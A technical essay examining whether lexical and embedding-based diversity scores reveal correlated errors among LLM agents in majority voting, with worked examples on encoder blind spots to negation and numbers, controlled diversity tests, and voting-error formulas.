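A cosine of 0.888 is high only if two texts about the same arithmetic problem would usually score lower, and their usual score depends on the encoder. Developers train most encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, adjusting the network until the cosine within a pair is higher than the cosine with other texts. Most of these other texts are about something else, so an encoder can do well in training by capturing the subject and the general meaning.

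The usual tests reward the same thing. Cao (2025) explains in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that human raters score sentence pairs from 0, for different topics, to 1, for complete equivalence. They give 0.6 to sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. An encoder that agrees with the raters will place two such sentences fairly close together, even if the information that differs is the answer.

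Agents that answer the same question write about the same subject, which raises the cosines between their outputs. Even unrelated texts can have high cosines. Among sentence pairs that humans rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity, Cao found cosines of 0.2 to 0.8 for most encoders, but of 0.6 to 1 for a widely used family called E5. If every pair had a cosine of 0.6, the lowest in that range, three sentences with nothing in common would have a Vendi score of 2.15. The theoretical maximum of 3 therefore doesn't show what a diverse team would score with such an encoder. To interpret Patel's figure, we would need to compare it with the cosines between outputs whose reasoning is clearly similar or clearly different.

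### Negation and numbers

Whether two agents agree can depend on a single word. To test how encoders handle "not", Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a negated copy of each pair's first sentence. Raters considered "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" almost equivalent, at 0.96. Eight of nine encoders gave the first sentence a higher cosine with its negation than with this paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. For mxbai-embed-large, the second encoder in Patel's study, the cosines were 0.93 for the negation and 0.89 for the paraphrase.

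With these cosines, the Vendi score wrongly rates two agents that agree as more diverse than two that disagree. Two agents that made the same claim in those two wordings would score 1.24, while they would score 1.16 if one made the claim and the other denied it.

A single pair could be unrepresentative, but Cao also reports averages. When raters had judged two sentences very similar (0.8 to 1), the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77.25% of cases. When the rating was 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases. When it was 0.2 or less, the negation was closer in 99.27%, as expected, because the other sentence was about something else. Agents that reach the same conclusion by different routes rarely write close paraphrases of each other, so the 0.6 to 0.8 group is probably the fairer comparison for them. In that group, the encoders did no better than chance at placing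 the paraphrase closer than the negation.

The vectors do contain information about negation. Cao improved the handling of negation without retraining the encoders, by giving more weight to the entries that differ most between paraphrases and negations. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about encoders that match texts with images. In those encoders, adding "not" to the name of a concept shifted the text's vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If both vectors have length 1, a shift of 0.31 still leaves a cosine of about 0.95. An ordinary cosine sums over all the entries, and the few that register negation make little difference to the total.

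Numbers pose a similar problem, though the best measurement is less direct. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an encoder should place "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" closer to the question than "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". Across all the number formats tested, the encoders picked the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, they were at chance.

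Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older designs. The best result was 74.2%, by NV-Embed-v2 on decimals such as 0.8. Yang and colleagues use this encoder for K\*, but it scored only 52.1% on the original questions, which have whole numbers from 1 to 999.

Deng and colleagues tested whether encoders place a number on the correct side of a threshold. A diversity score only needs the encoder to keep two numbers apart, which is easier. An encoder could fail their test and still move the vector a long way when "20%" becomes "5%", as long as the movement was unrelated to the question. Their result does show that distances between embeddings carry little usable information about numerical size. One has to measure, with the encoder being used, whether an answer of 5 cents lies any further from an answer of 10 cents than a rewording of the 10-cent answer does.

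The longer a rationale is, the less likely its embedding is to register a change in the final number. If an encoder simply averaged the vectors of 200 tokens, replacing one token would move the average by 1/200 of the difference between the old and new vectors. Changing the register from formal to chatty might replace 50 tokens. Real encoders let tokens influence each other, so the proportion is not exact, but a single number at the end of a long rationale is still only one of many tokens that affect the embedding.

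### Style, and the choice of encoder

Writing style affects the spread of embeddings, but the effect depends on the encoder. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) reports that style influences spread in both French and English, although topic has a stronger effect. Stylistic variation increased the spread with some encoders, including the small and popular all-MiniLM-L12-v2. It had little or no effect with others, such as voyage-2, and sometimes decreased the spread with mistral-embed. Readability, sentence complexity and function words such as "the" and "of" explained part of the effect, and punctuation explained less.

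Topic outweighs style in embeddings, which helps when comparing collections of texts on many subjects. It helps much less with a team of agents, because the question fixes their topic. Their answers can still vary in style, reasoning and conclusion, and personas change style almost by definition. A "concise expert" and a "methodical solver" will differ in length and layout even when they make the same mistake. An easy way to measure how far this alone moves their vectors for a given encoder is to embed one answer as prose and again as a numbered list, then compare the cosine between those versions with the cosine between two different answers in the same format.

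Su and colleagues tested diversity measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They controlled the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. With the MiniLM encoder, the Vendi score reached an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, where 1 is perfect. The best measure, which uses a graph built from the embeddings, reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did much worse on these sentences than on simulated data, and they advise against using it.

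This is good evidence that the Vendi score is the better summary of an embedding space, at least for large collections. But the true order in the test was based on topic, and agents answering the same question all share a topic. The test also used single sentences, whereas agents often write paragraphs.

The results also depended on the encoder. With MiniLM, mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting either the number of topics or their evenness. With an encoder from the Qwen3 family it was reasonable at both, and with one based on E5 it was good at detecting evenness only. When Su and colleagues switched to an encoder designed to represent style, the measures no longer tracked the topics at all, because even a sound formula can only summarise the differences that the encoder represents in the vectors.

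Su and colleagues, like Patel, therefore recommend testing an encoder before relying on it. Patel suggests checking on a separate sample whether outputs that are farther apart are more likely to give different answers. This test requires the agents' conclusions in a common notation, but no answer key. It should only compare outputs that answer the same question, because differences in topic would otherwise make almost any encoder look good.

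## Variation in wording and variation in meaning: the controlled tests

Researchers can test what a diversity score responds to by applying it to sets of texts whose diversity they have fixed in advance. Tevet and Berant did this in 2020, in what Guo and colleagues believe was the first systematic test of such scores. Tevet and Berant distinguish variation in how people say something (form diversity) from variation in what they say (content diversity).

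Their example is a set of replies to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The replies "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" differ in content. The researchers treat "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" as different only in form, because both tell the latecomer that nothing important happened.

Writers can easily reword a text without changing its content. But different content almost always requires at least one different word, so even a score that only counts words will detect some differences in content. The tests measure how much of this difference such a score detects, and how much more an embedding detects.

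Each test has a setting that controls diversity, such as an instruction to the writers. The researchers produce sets of texts at different settings, score each set and calculate the rank correlation between score and setting.

### Raising the temperature

In the first test, Tevet and Berant varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2. Two models, MASS and GPT-2, wrote sets of ten responses for three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing three words from a film script. Both models are now outdated, but developers still use the diversity scores.

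| Rank correlation with temperature | Story endings | Replies | Film lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Distinct-n here is averaged over n from 1 to 5. The score from Sentence-BERT, an encoder, rises as the average cosine similarity between the responses falls. Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than the human ratings did. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature changes a text's wording much more than its meaning.

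The gap between distinct-n and the human ratings is weak evidence for that inference. It is only 0.07 to 0.12, and it disappeared when the raters compared two sets instead of rating one at a time. The correlation with the difference in temperature was then 0.87 to 0.89 for the raters and 0.86 to 0.91 for distinct-n. Quality may also have affected the ratings. At temperature 0.25, the model ended a story about a house fire with "It was a fire" again and again. At 1.1, one ending was "It turned out to be a mechanic." Tevet and Berant had found in a pilot that people give incoherent sets low marks for diversity. They told the raters to ignore quality, but some may not have managed to.

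Guo and colleagues more recently found a similar pattern in six newer models. Raising the temperature increased the lexical diversity of the models' stories, but semantic diversity, measured with Sentence-BERT, showed no consistent trend. However, the study used thousands of prompts and took only one story from each, so much of the variation in meaning came from the prompts at every temperature. It might have missed a change in how much several answers to the same prompt differ. Developers who raise the temperature to make their agents differ can expect distinct-n to rise whether or not the agents' answers change, so the increase is not evidence that the answers have changed.

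### Five answers, or one answer five times

For the second test, Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to write five responses each, as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the form. This gave 200 sets of five responses for each task, half with high content diversity and half with low.

| Rank correlation with the true class | Story endings | Replies | Film lines |
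|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Because the true class has only two values, a score that separated the classes perfectly, with no ties, would reach a correlation of about 0.87, not 1. The human ratings of story endings therefore separated the classes almost perfectly. Tevet and Berant also calculated the share of sets that each score would classify correctly with the best possible cut-off. This was 67% to 77% for distinct-n, 79% to 90% for Sentence-BERT and 81% to 95% for the human ratings, compared with 50% for guessing.

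Distinct-n does carry some information about content, then, as one would expect if new messages need new words. To remove this information, the researchers collected 6,000 sets, sorted them by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40 and drew equally many sets of each class from every group. This selection kept about half of the sets and, by design, reduced the correlation between distinct-n and class to zero.

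The correlation for Sentence-BERT embeddings fell from 0.75 to 0.63 on story endings, from 0.68 to 0.53 on replies and from 0.80 to 0.73 on film lines. Part of their earlier success had therefore come from differences in form. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) likewise describes embeddings as a mixture of meaning and style. But most of the correlation remained, so Sentence-BERT does respond to content. Human raters, who judged a sample of the selected sets, did better, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.84.

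In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) used the same data to test a new score, based on how hard it is for a language model to predict one response given the others. With the best cut-off, it classified 84.6% of the film-line sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for the older Sentence-BERT encoder. They also found that workers had often chosen an unusually dramatic story ending to rephrase, so the low-diversity sets differ from the others in subject matter as well as in variety. This flaw mainly affects scores like theirs, which depend on how surprising each text is, but it shows how hard it is to change diversity alone.

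### The test with newer models

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025), GPT-4-turbo and two smaller models each wrote four sentences containing a few given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". In one set, three sentences describe a couple walking their dog and the fourth has them leaving it at home. Another set consists of near-paraphrases about the daily walk. Zhang and colleagues subtract self-BLEU from 1, so a higher score means more diversity. The first set scored 0.49 and the paraphrases 0.59, even though the first set varies more in meaning. A Vendi score computed from embeddings ranked the sets correctly, at 2.69 and 1.92.

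To see whether this was typical, they replaced two of the four sentences in each set with paraphrases of the other two. Across 200 sets, the self-BLEU scores before and after the replacement overlapped heavily. Chamfer distance, the average embedding distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, distinguished the original sets from the altered ones much better.

That comparison makes Chamfer distance look more sensitive to lost content than it is. After the replacement, every sentence has a paraphrase beside it, so the distance to the nearest neighbour must fall sharply. For sets by GPT-4-turbo, it fell from 20.1 to 3.1. Sets made of one sentence, two paraphrases of it and one unrelated sentence also contain two ideas, yet they scored 9.5, because the unrelated sentence has no close neighbour. Mean cosine distance fell less, by 25%, when paraphrases replaced half the sentences, and the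 reversed self-BLEU fell by 19%, so on average both kinds of score reflected the loss of content.

Zhang and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, judge which of two sets was more diverse, and counted how often each score agreed.

| Agreement with GPT-4o on sets by GPT-4-turbo | Well-formed sentences | Nonsense or shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Embedding scores | 71% to 80% | about 81% |

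Over all these sets, self-BLEU agreed with the GPT-4o judge 48.4% of the time, no better than chance. But roughly three quarters of the disagreements came from nonsense and scrambled text, which self-BLEU scores as highly novel. The judge had instructions not to count nonsense as diversity, and Zhang and colleagues checked its judgments against human ones only for well-formed sets, where the two agreed 80.6% of the time. Current models rarely produce scrambled sentences, so the left-hand column is the better guide for a team of agents. In that column, the embedding scores have a small and uneven advantage.

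### When the two kinds of score disagree

In ordinary use nobody fixes the diversity in advance, and how lexical and semantic diversity scores relate depends on what varies. Guo and colleagues compared the two scores across six models and five tasks, including translation, news summaries and stories. They found a correlation of −0.14 and concluded that a rich vocabulary is independent of variety in meaning.

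This result supports a narrower claim than it appears to. Counting each combination of model and task as one observation gives only 30, too few to distinguish −0.14 from zero. The figure also reflects differences between tasks. Human-written news summaries, for example, had a limited vocabulary but the widest range of meaning of the five tasks, presumably because each was about a different event. A team of agents answers one question at a time, and in that setting the workers' sets with more varied content also tended to have more varied wording.

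The same study also compared models with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In story writing, the tuned models had higher lexical diversity but lower semantic diversity than the untuned ones. Most agents run on tuned models, so a varied vocabulary in their outputs is poor evidence of varied ideas.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared five arrangements of roles in groups of agents that discussed a research topic and wrote a proposal together. Each arrangement produced 1,000 proposals. The lexical score in the table is a version of distinct-3 that leaves out common words and gives rare phrases more weight.

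| Roles of the agents | Lexical score | Vendi score | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career peers | 0.788 | 8.08 | 0.311 |
| Senior leader with juniors | 0.780 | 6.93 | 0.296 |
| Mixed ranks | 0.781 | 6.08 | 0.272 |
| No assigned roles | 0.638 | 5.57 | 0.285 |
| Experts from different fields | 0.734 | 4.65 | 0.225 |

The scores give similar rankings at the top of the table but different ones at the bottom. The rank correlation between the lexical score and the Vendi score is 0.8, although five arrangements are too few to conclude much from that. The agents without roles were by far the least diverse on the lexical score, while the experts from different fields were the least diverse on both embedding scores, even when Chen and colleagues switched to another encoder.

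### Wording, reasoning and conclusion

Even a content measure that matched the crowd workers' instructions every time would not show whether agents reach the same conclusion, because content includes the reasoning as well as the answer.

Suppose we ask four agents how much a square's area grows when each side grows by 10%. The right answer is 21%, because the larger square adds a strip worth 10% of the original area along each of two sides, plus a corner worth 1% where the strips meet. The agents might answer as follows.

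| Agent | Output | Reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two strips along the sides add 10% each, so the area grows by 20% | Geometric | 20%, wrong |
| B | One edge gains a band worth a tenth, its neighbour gains another: a fifth in total | Geometric | 20%, wrong |
| C | (1 + 0.1)² is roughly 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, so the area grows by 20% | Algebraic | 20%, wrong |
| D | Two strips along the sides add 10% each and the corner adds 1%, so the area grows by 21% | Geometric | 21%, right |

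A and B differ only in wording. A and C differ in reasoning, since A adds up pieces of a drawing while C expands a square and drops the last term. That term, 0.1 × 0.1, is the corner that A leaves out, so the two derivations contain the same mistake in different notation. D follows the same steps as A but includes the corner, so it reaches a different conclusion.

Of the 14 words in A's output, 13 also occur in D's, six in C's and none in B's. Counting shared words therefore makes A and D look the most alike, although they disagree about the answer, and A and B the least alike. A good content score would correct the error with A and B by placing them close together, but it should still rate A and C as diverse, because their content differs. That rating would be correct by the definition of content diversity, but a developer would be wrong to read it as a sign of independence. On this question,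 A, B and C all answer 20% and outvote D.

Different reasoning may still be useful because algebra and geometry have different pitfalls, so two agents that use different methods might share fewer mistakes over many questions. This has to be tested, because the difference between their texts does not show whether they do.

The controlled tests do not show whether agents err independently either, because their tasks have no right answers. Any sensible story ending, for example, is acceptable. Su and colleagues list other ways researchers have checked diversity scores, such as varying the number of paraphrases or collecting ratings from people or language models. These checks also concern how varied the texts are, not whether they are correct. Some researchers have compared the scores with performance on a further task, but Su and colleagues warn that something other than diversity may cause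 the gains. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that responses can be "diverse" by their own measure and still "fail uniformly".

*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses a score that comes closer to comparing conclusions. A model classifies whether one response follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions raise the diversity score and entailments lower it. On the crowd workers' data, the best version of the score correlated at 0.64 with human ratings of diversity. In the square example, such a score could in principle separate A from D, since an area cannot grow by both 20% and 21%. But longer outputs may contradict each other on an intermediate step and still reach the same answer, so the method works best on the conclusions alone.

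### Tasks where content is the right target

In brainstorming, the difference between content and conclusion hardly matters, because each idea is itself a result, and five ideas with different content are five different results. Someone reads the list and picks from it rather than taking a vote, so a reworded duplicate wastes a place. The same applies to story endings, or to a list of possible causes of a fault that an engineer will check one by one.

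Embedding scores have direct support for such tasks. Chen and colleagues showed five doctoral students pairs of proposal sets and asked which set had more diverse research ideas. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of cases, and mean cosine distance matched it in 81%. All proposals had the same format, with a title, background, hypothesis and method, which reduced the influence of layout and style on the embeddings. Developers can easily do the same. Chen and colleagues add that low diversity is appropriate for questions with a settled answer, as in physics, and that forcing agents to differ on these may lead them to make things up, although they did not test this.

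*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between combining outputs to find a reliable answer and keeping them separate for their variety. Its method searches for a set of instructions that make one model behave in different ways while maintaining a minimum quality. Averaged over four creative tasks and three models, a language model's rating of the outputs' diversity rose from 1.92 to 3.43 on a five-point scale, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. That can be worthwhile when a person will choose the best story from a list. In a vote every output counts, so a similar loss of accuracy would be worthwhile only if the agents also made fewer mistakes in common, which a diversity rating does not measure.

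## Why the text alone does not fix the correlation of errors

Many of the faults described so far, such as an encoder's low sensitivity to the word "not", are specific to particular scores, and better tools may remove them. But even a perfect measure of how much texts differ would not determine the correctness correlation. The argument has four premises.

1. An output's text depends on its conclusion and on much else, including persona, format, length, method and chance.
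2. The rest can vary while the conclusion stays the same, and the conclusion can vary while nearly all the rest stays the same.
3. A text score compares outputs that answer one question, whereas correctness correlation is a fact about many questions.
4. Whether a conclusion is correct depends on the right answer, which the score does not use.

If these premises hold, a given text score is compatible with any correctness correlation from none to complete.

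### Wording and conclusion vary separately

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) discusses cases where a language model answers the same question several times. The examples cover all four combinations of varied or uniform text and the same or different conclusions.

| | Same conclusion | Different conclusions |
|---|---|---|
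| Varied text | Which sector of construction do refineries and mills belong to? The industrial sector, in differently built sentences | What does the protein stard10 do? It helps cells move, or controls genetic recombination, or regulates fat metabolism |
| Uniform text | Which country has fado as its national music? Portugal, in almost the same sentence each time | What does the drug sotorasib target? Sometimes KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D |

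A text score separates the top row from the bottom row, but the result of a vote depends on the column and on which conclusion is right. Both answers in the left-hand column happen to be right, but Set P, where three agents worded "10 cents" differently, belongs in the same cell as the refineries, and all its answers are wrong.

### One question and many questions

The example of easy and hard questions showed that agents can err independently on each question and still have correlated errors across many questions. Dietrich (2008) makes the same point about judges in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*. The judges' votes are correlated across cases because misleading evidence or a hot courtroom affects all of them at once.

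Shared difficulty can have a large effect. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used copies of one model to observe a teammate in the card game Hanabi. A statistical model based only on the teammate's difficulty and the language model's accuracy predicted that the copies would err together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Developers calculate a text diversity score for one question at a time, which hides this source of correlation. Averaging the scores over many questions does not reveal it, because the average measures how much the texts differed, not which questions the agents got wrong.

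### The missing answer key

As Dietrich points out, an observer who sees strong evidence for one verdict can predict that most judges will vote for it. But such evidence can be misleading, since an innocent defendant may confess to protect the real murderer. The observer therefore knows that most judges will be right or most will be wrong, but can't tell which without knowing whether the defendant is guilty, the very question the judges are trying to decide.

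A developer who reads several agents' outputs is in the same position. If three agents each write a fluent derivation concluding that a square's area grows by 20% when its sides grow by 10%, the developer can see that they agree, and perhaps that the question makes 20% an attractive answer. The developer can't tell that all three are wrong without knowing that the right answer is 21%.

### Two teams with the same writing styles

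Suppose two teams of three agents answer 125 yes-or-no questions, and every agent gets 100 (80%) right. In each team, one agent writes formally, one writes casually and one writes in numbered steps. The agents in one team all fail on the same 25 questions, while those in the other fail independently.

| | Shared failures | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 100 questions | 64 questions |
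| Two right, one wrong | 0 | 48 |
| One right, two wrong | 0 | 12 |
| All three wrong | 25 | 1 |
| Majority right | 100 (80%) | 112 (89.6%) |
| Correctness correlation | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose each agent writes 199 words of reasoning in its own style and then "yes" or "no". Suppose also that the three rationales for a question always contain 300 distinct words in total, not counting "yes" and "no", whichever answers they support. Distinct-1 is then 301/600 if the agents agree and 302/600 if they split. The team with shared failures always agrees, so it averages 0.5017. The team with independent failures splits on 60 questions and averages 0.5025. The two averages would be identical if one agent in the team with shared failures replaced one occurrence of a repeated word with a new word on each of 60 questions.

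Embeddings may not separate the teams either. If opposite conclusions lower the cosine between two long outputs by 0.01, a team's mean cosine falls by 0.0067 on each question where it splits, because two of its three pairs disagree. With 60 splits in 125 questions, the overall mean falls by 0.0032, much less than the range of 0.011 among the mean cosines in Patel's second run. The drop of 0.01 is an assumption, and the splits would be detectable with an encoder that responded strongly to conclusions.

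On open-ended questions, even a perfect count of different conclusions may not help much, because agents that fail together can give different wrong answers. Suppose the team with shared failures gives three different wrong answers to each of its 25 failed questions, while agents in the other team that are wrong on the same question give the same wrong answer. The first team then averages 1.40 different conclusions per question and the second 1.48, but their votes are still right on 80% and 89.6% of questions.

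These teams are two cases of a general formula in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026). Let P be the chance that an agent errs on a particular question. It is the same for all three agents but may vary between questions, and on any one question the agents err independently. The chance that at least two of them err, averaged over questions, is

E[3P² − 2P³]

If P is 0.2 on every question, the vote's error rate is 0.104, as in the team with independent failures. If P is 1 on a fifth of the questions and 0 on the rest, the error rate is 0.2, so voting gains nothing. In one of many intermediate cases, P is 0.6 on a fifth of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but the correctness correlation is 0.25 and the vote scores 84.8%. The formula does not depend on wording, so the same three styles could accompany any of these patterns.

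### Disagreement is not the aim either

Agreement on a right answer does no harm, so it is not enough for developers to look for agents whose conclusions differ. On the 64 questions that all three independent agents answered correctly, any disagreement would have required at least one wrong answer.

Disagreement among agents can lower or raise the error of a majority vote. In the team with independent failures, 20% of the 375 individual votes are wrong. On 48 questions, two right votes outvote one wrong vote, which removes 12.8 percentage points of error. On 12 questions, two wrong votes outvote one right vote, which adds 3.2 points. The majority vote's error is therefore 20 − 12.8 + 3.2 = 10.4%. Without the answer key, all 60 of these questions look the same, with two agents against one.

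In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) conclude that when predictions count only as right or wrong, the effect of diversity depends on what the right answers are. They advise against maximising diversity, which they regard as one side of a trade-off.

Averaging numerical estimates is different, because the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their spread (their mean squared distance from the average). Wood and colleagues cite this result, a 1994 theorem by Krogh and Vedelsby. Suppose three agents estimate a quantity at 10, 14 and 18. The average is 14 and the spread is 10.7. Whether the true value is 15 or 30, the squared error of the average is 10.7 lower than the agents' mean squared error. So the spread measures how much averaging improves on a typical agent, and we can calculate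 it without knowing the true value. But it does not measure how accurate the average is, since the squared error of the average is 1 if the true value is 15 and 256 if it is 30. The theorem does not apply to votes, and Wood and colleagues warn that people often wrongly cite it as the reason why all ensembles work.

### What the conclusions can tell without a key

The text does contain the conclusions, and a developer who extracts them can count how often two agents disagree. For yes-or-no questions and two agents with the same accuracy, p, this rate of disagreement, d, determines the correctness correlation:

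φ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

However, the formula also requires the agents' accuracy. If two agents disagree on 10% of the questions, φ is −0.05 when each is right 95% of the time and 0.79 when each is right 60% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the agents' accuracies and how often they disagree still do not determine φ. Suppose two agents are each right on 80 questions out of 100 and disagree on 20. If both are wrong on those 20, with different wrong answers, φ is 1. If each is right on a different 10 of the 20, and both give the same wrong answer on 10 other questions, φ is 0.375.

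Statisticians have found ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled predictions by assuming that errors are independent. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) assumes that, given the right answer, one classifier's errors are independent of any other's. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that its estimates converge on the true accuracies under standard independence assumptions. Assuming independence would be misleading for the team with shared failures, whose agents agree on all 125 questions. Three independent agents with 80% accuracy would all agree on only 52% of yes-or-no questions, so anyone who assumed independence would conclude from this team's complete agreement that its agents hardly ever err.

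### Different wording as evidence of different reasoning

A developer might still expect text diversity scores to help predict how correlated agents' errors are, even though the text alone does not determine this. Agents that write differently may also reason differently, which may lead them to make different mistakes.

A text score cannot determine the correctness correlation, but the two may still tend to rise and fall together among the agents that people actually build. That depends on two empirical links, because different text must go with different reasoning and different reasoning must go with different errors. Either link can fail. In the square example, the geometric and algebraic derivations look different but leave out the same term. Comparing text distance with shared failure, both among personas on one base model and among different models, can show how often different text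 indicates different errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* makes such a comparison and treats similarity of meaning and shared failure as different properties.

Samples with varied text can still fail on the same hard questions, but some papers assume that such samples err independently instead of testing it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes reaching very high reliability by voting over many model runs. Its main error model assumes that runs with different random seeds err independently, and it cites earlier work on "diverse sampling" as evidence. It also considers what happens if this assumption is relaxed.

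*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) proves that an upper limit on the error of a majority vote falls as the correlation between agents' correctness falls. In a parenthesis, it describes reducing positive correlation as "increasing diversity". The proof is sound, but it considers only whether each agent's answers are right or wrong. Making the outputs more varied in some other sense lowers the limit only if it also lowers that correlation. The limit is also loose. For three agents that are each right 80% of the time, the limit is 37% if their errors are independent and 64% if they are completely correlated, while the majority vote's actual error rates are 10.4% and 20%.

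### Variety that predicts error

There is good evidence that variety among one model's repeated answers is related to correctness. Ngu, Lee and Shakarian (2023), in *Diversity Measures*, asked GPT-3.5 questions repeatedly and measured the variety of its answers in three ways, including their entropy and the average distance of their embeddings from the central point. More variety generally went with more failures. At a temperature of 0.7, a straight line relating entropy to the failure rate had an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.81 to 0.97 on three datasets.

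Those figures describe groups of at least 100 questions. Each point on the graphs is the failure rate for all questions above (or below) some level of entropy, so neighbouring points share most of their questions, which smooths the curve. Predicting single failures was harder. On a set of algebra word problems, one classifier trained on the variety measures caught 69% of the wrong answers, but only 41% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

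The embedding measure did worst on the same word problems when Ngu and colleagues used it to choose between prompts. They suggest that numbers with very different meanings can have similar embeddings, such as when one answer lacks a minus sign. On the other two datasets, the trend reversed in some conditions with high failure rates, possibly because a model that usually gets a question wrong is more likely to reach the right answer if its answers vary.

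Later methods measure variety in meaning. To calculate semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers, group those that imply each other, and take the entropy over the groups. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, they report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as different. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

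*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined this by allowing for answers that are similar but not equivalent. Its measure is the same entropy of eigenvalues that underlies the Vendi score. In that paper a high score is a sign that the model may be wrong, whereas a developer checking a team of agents takes a high score as reassurance. If the agents share a base model, the same spread of conclusions might only mean that the model is guessing.

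Variety among one agent's answers helps to estimate how likely that agent is to be wrong, but not whether another agent will be wrong on the same questions. Suppose every agent in the two teams above always gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Each agent's repeated answers then have zero variety on all 125 questions, yet the correctness correlation is 1 in one team and 0 in the other.

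Repeated mistakes of this kind are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its most likely response. In tests on four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent ones with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores follow almost by definition, since self-consistent errors have no variety to detect. More informatively, these errors did not become rarer in larger models, while the other errors did.

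Models share some self-consistent errors but not others. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also consistent errors of Llama3.1-70B. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both were wrong on 14 of 46 graduate-level science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of these, or 71%, compared with 38% expected by chance. The figures do not conflict, because Tan and colleagues counted only errors that the second model repeated every time, as a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, while Ding's figure covers only questions that both models missed, on a test with four options. In either study, a developer who saw only that the first model kept repeating its answers could not have known which of its errors the second model shared.

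Ding's main study also shows how weakly agreement predicts correctness on hard questions. It used 265,000 samples that 53 people collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The rank correlation between how much a model's samples agreed and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A few questions may have had faulty answer keys, and some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option letters.

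The relation between variety and error also changes with a model's settings, so a level of variety that suggests errors in one setting may not do so in another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so voting did not become clearly less useful overall.

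Variety in agents' answers can still give a clue about shared failures. If two agents each give varying answers to the same questions, those questions are probably hard for both, and the agents will tend to fail on them together. A second model can also help detect errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model, and reports that this predicts errors better than the first model's own uncertainty. But a second model prone to the same mistake will tend to assign the wrong answer a high probability, so this method is likely to be weakest on shared errors.

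### Nearly identical answers

Two agents whose outputs match exactly on every question are redundant, because they have the same right-or-wrong record. Agents that write almost the same thing may not be redundant, because a small difference in text can determine whether an answer is right. The two answers about sotorasib differ by one letter, and only one is right. Deng and colleagues give the example of two medical notes that differ only in recording a blood pressure of 120/80, which is normal, or 180/110, which is dangerous.

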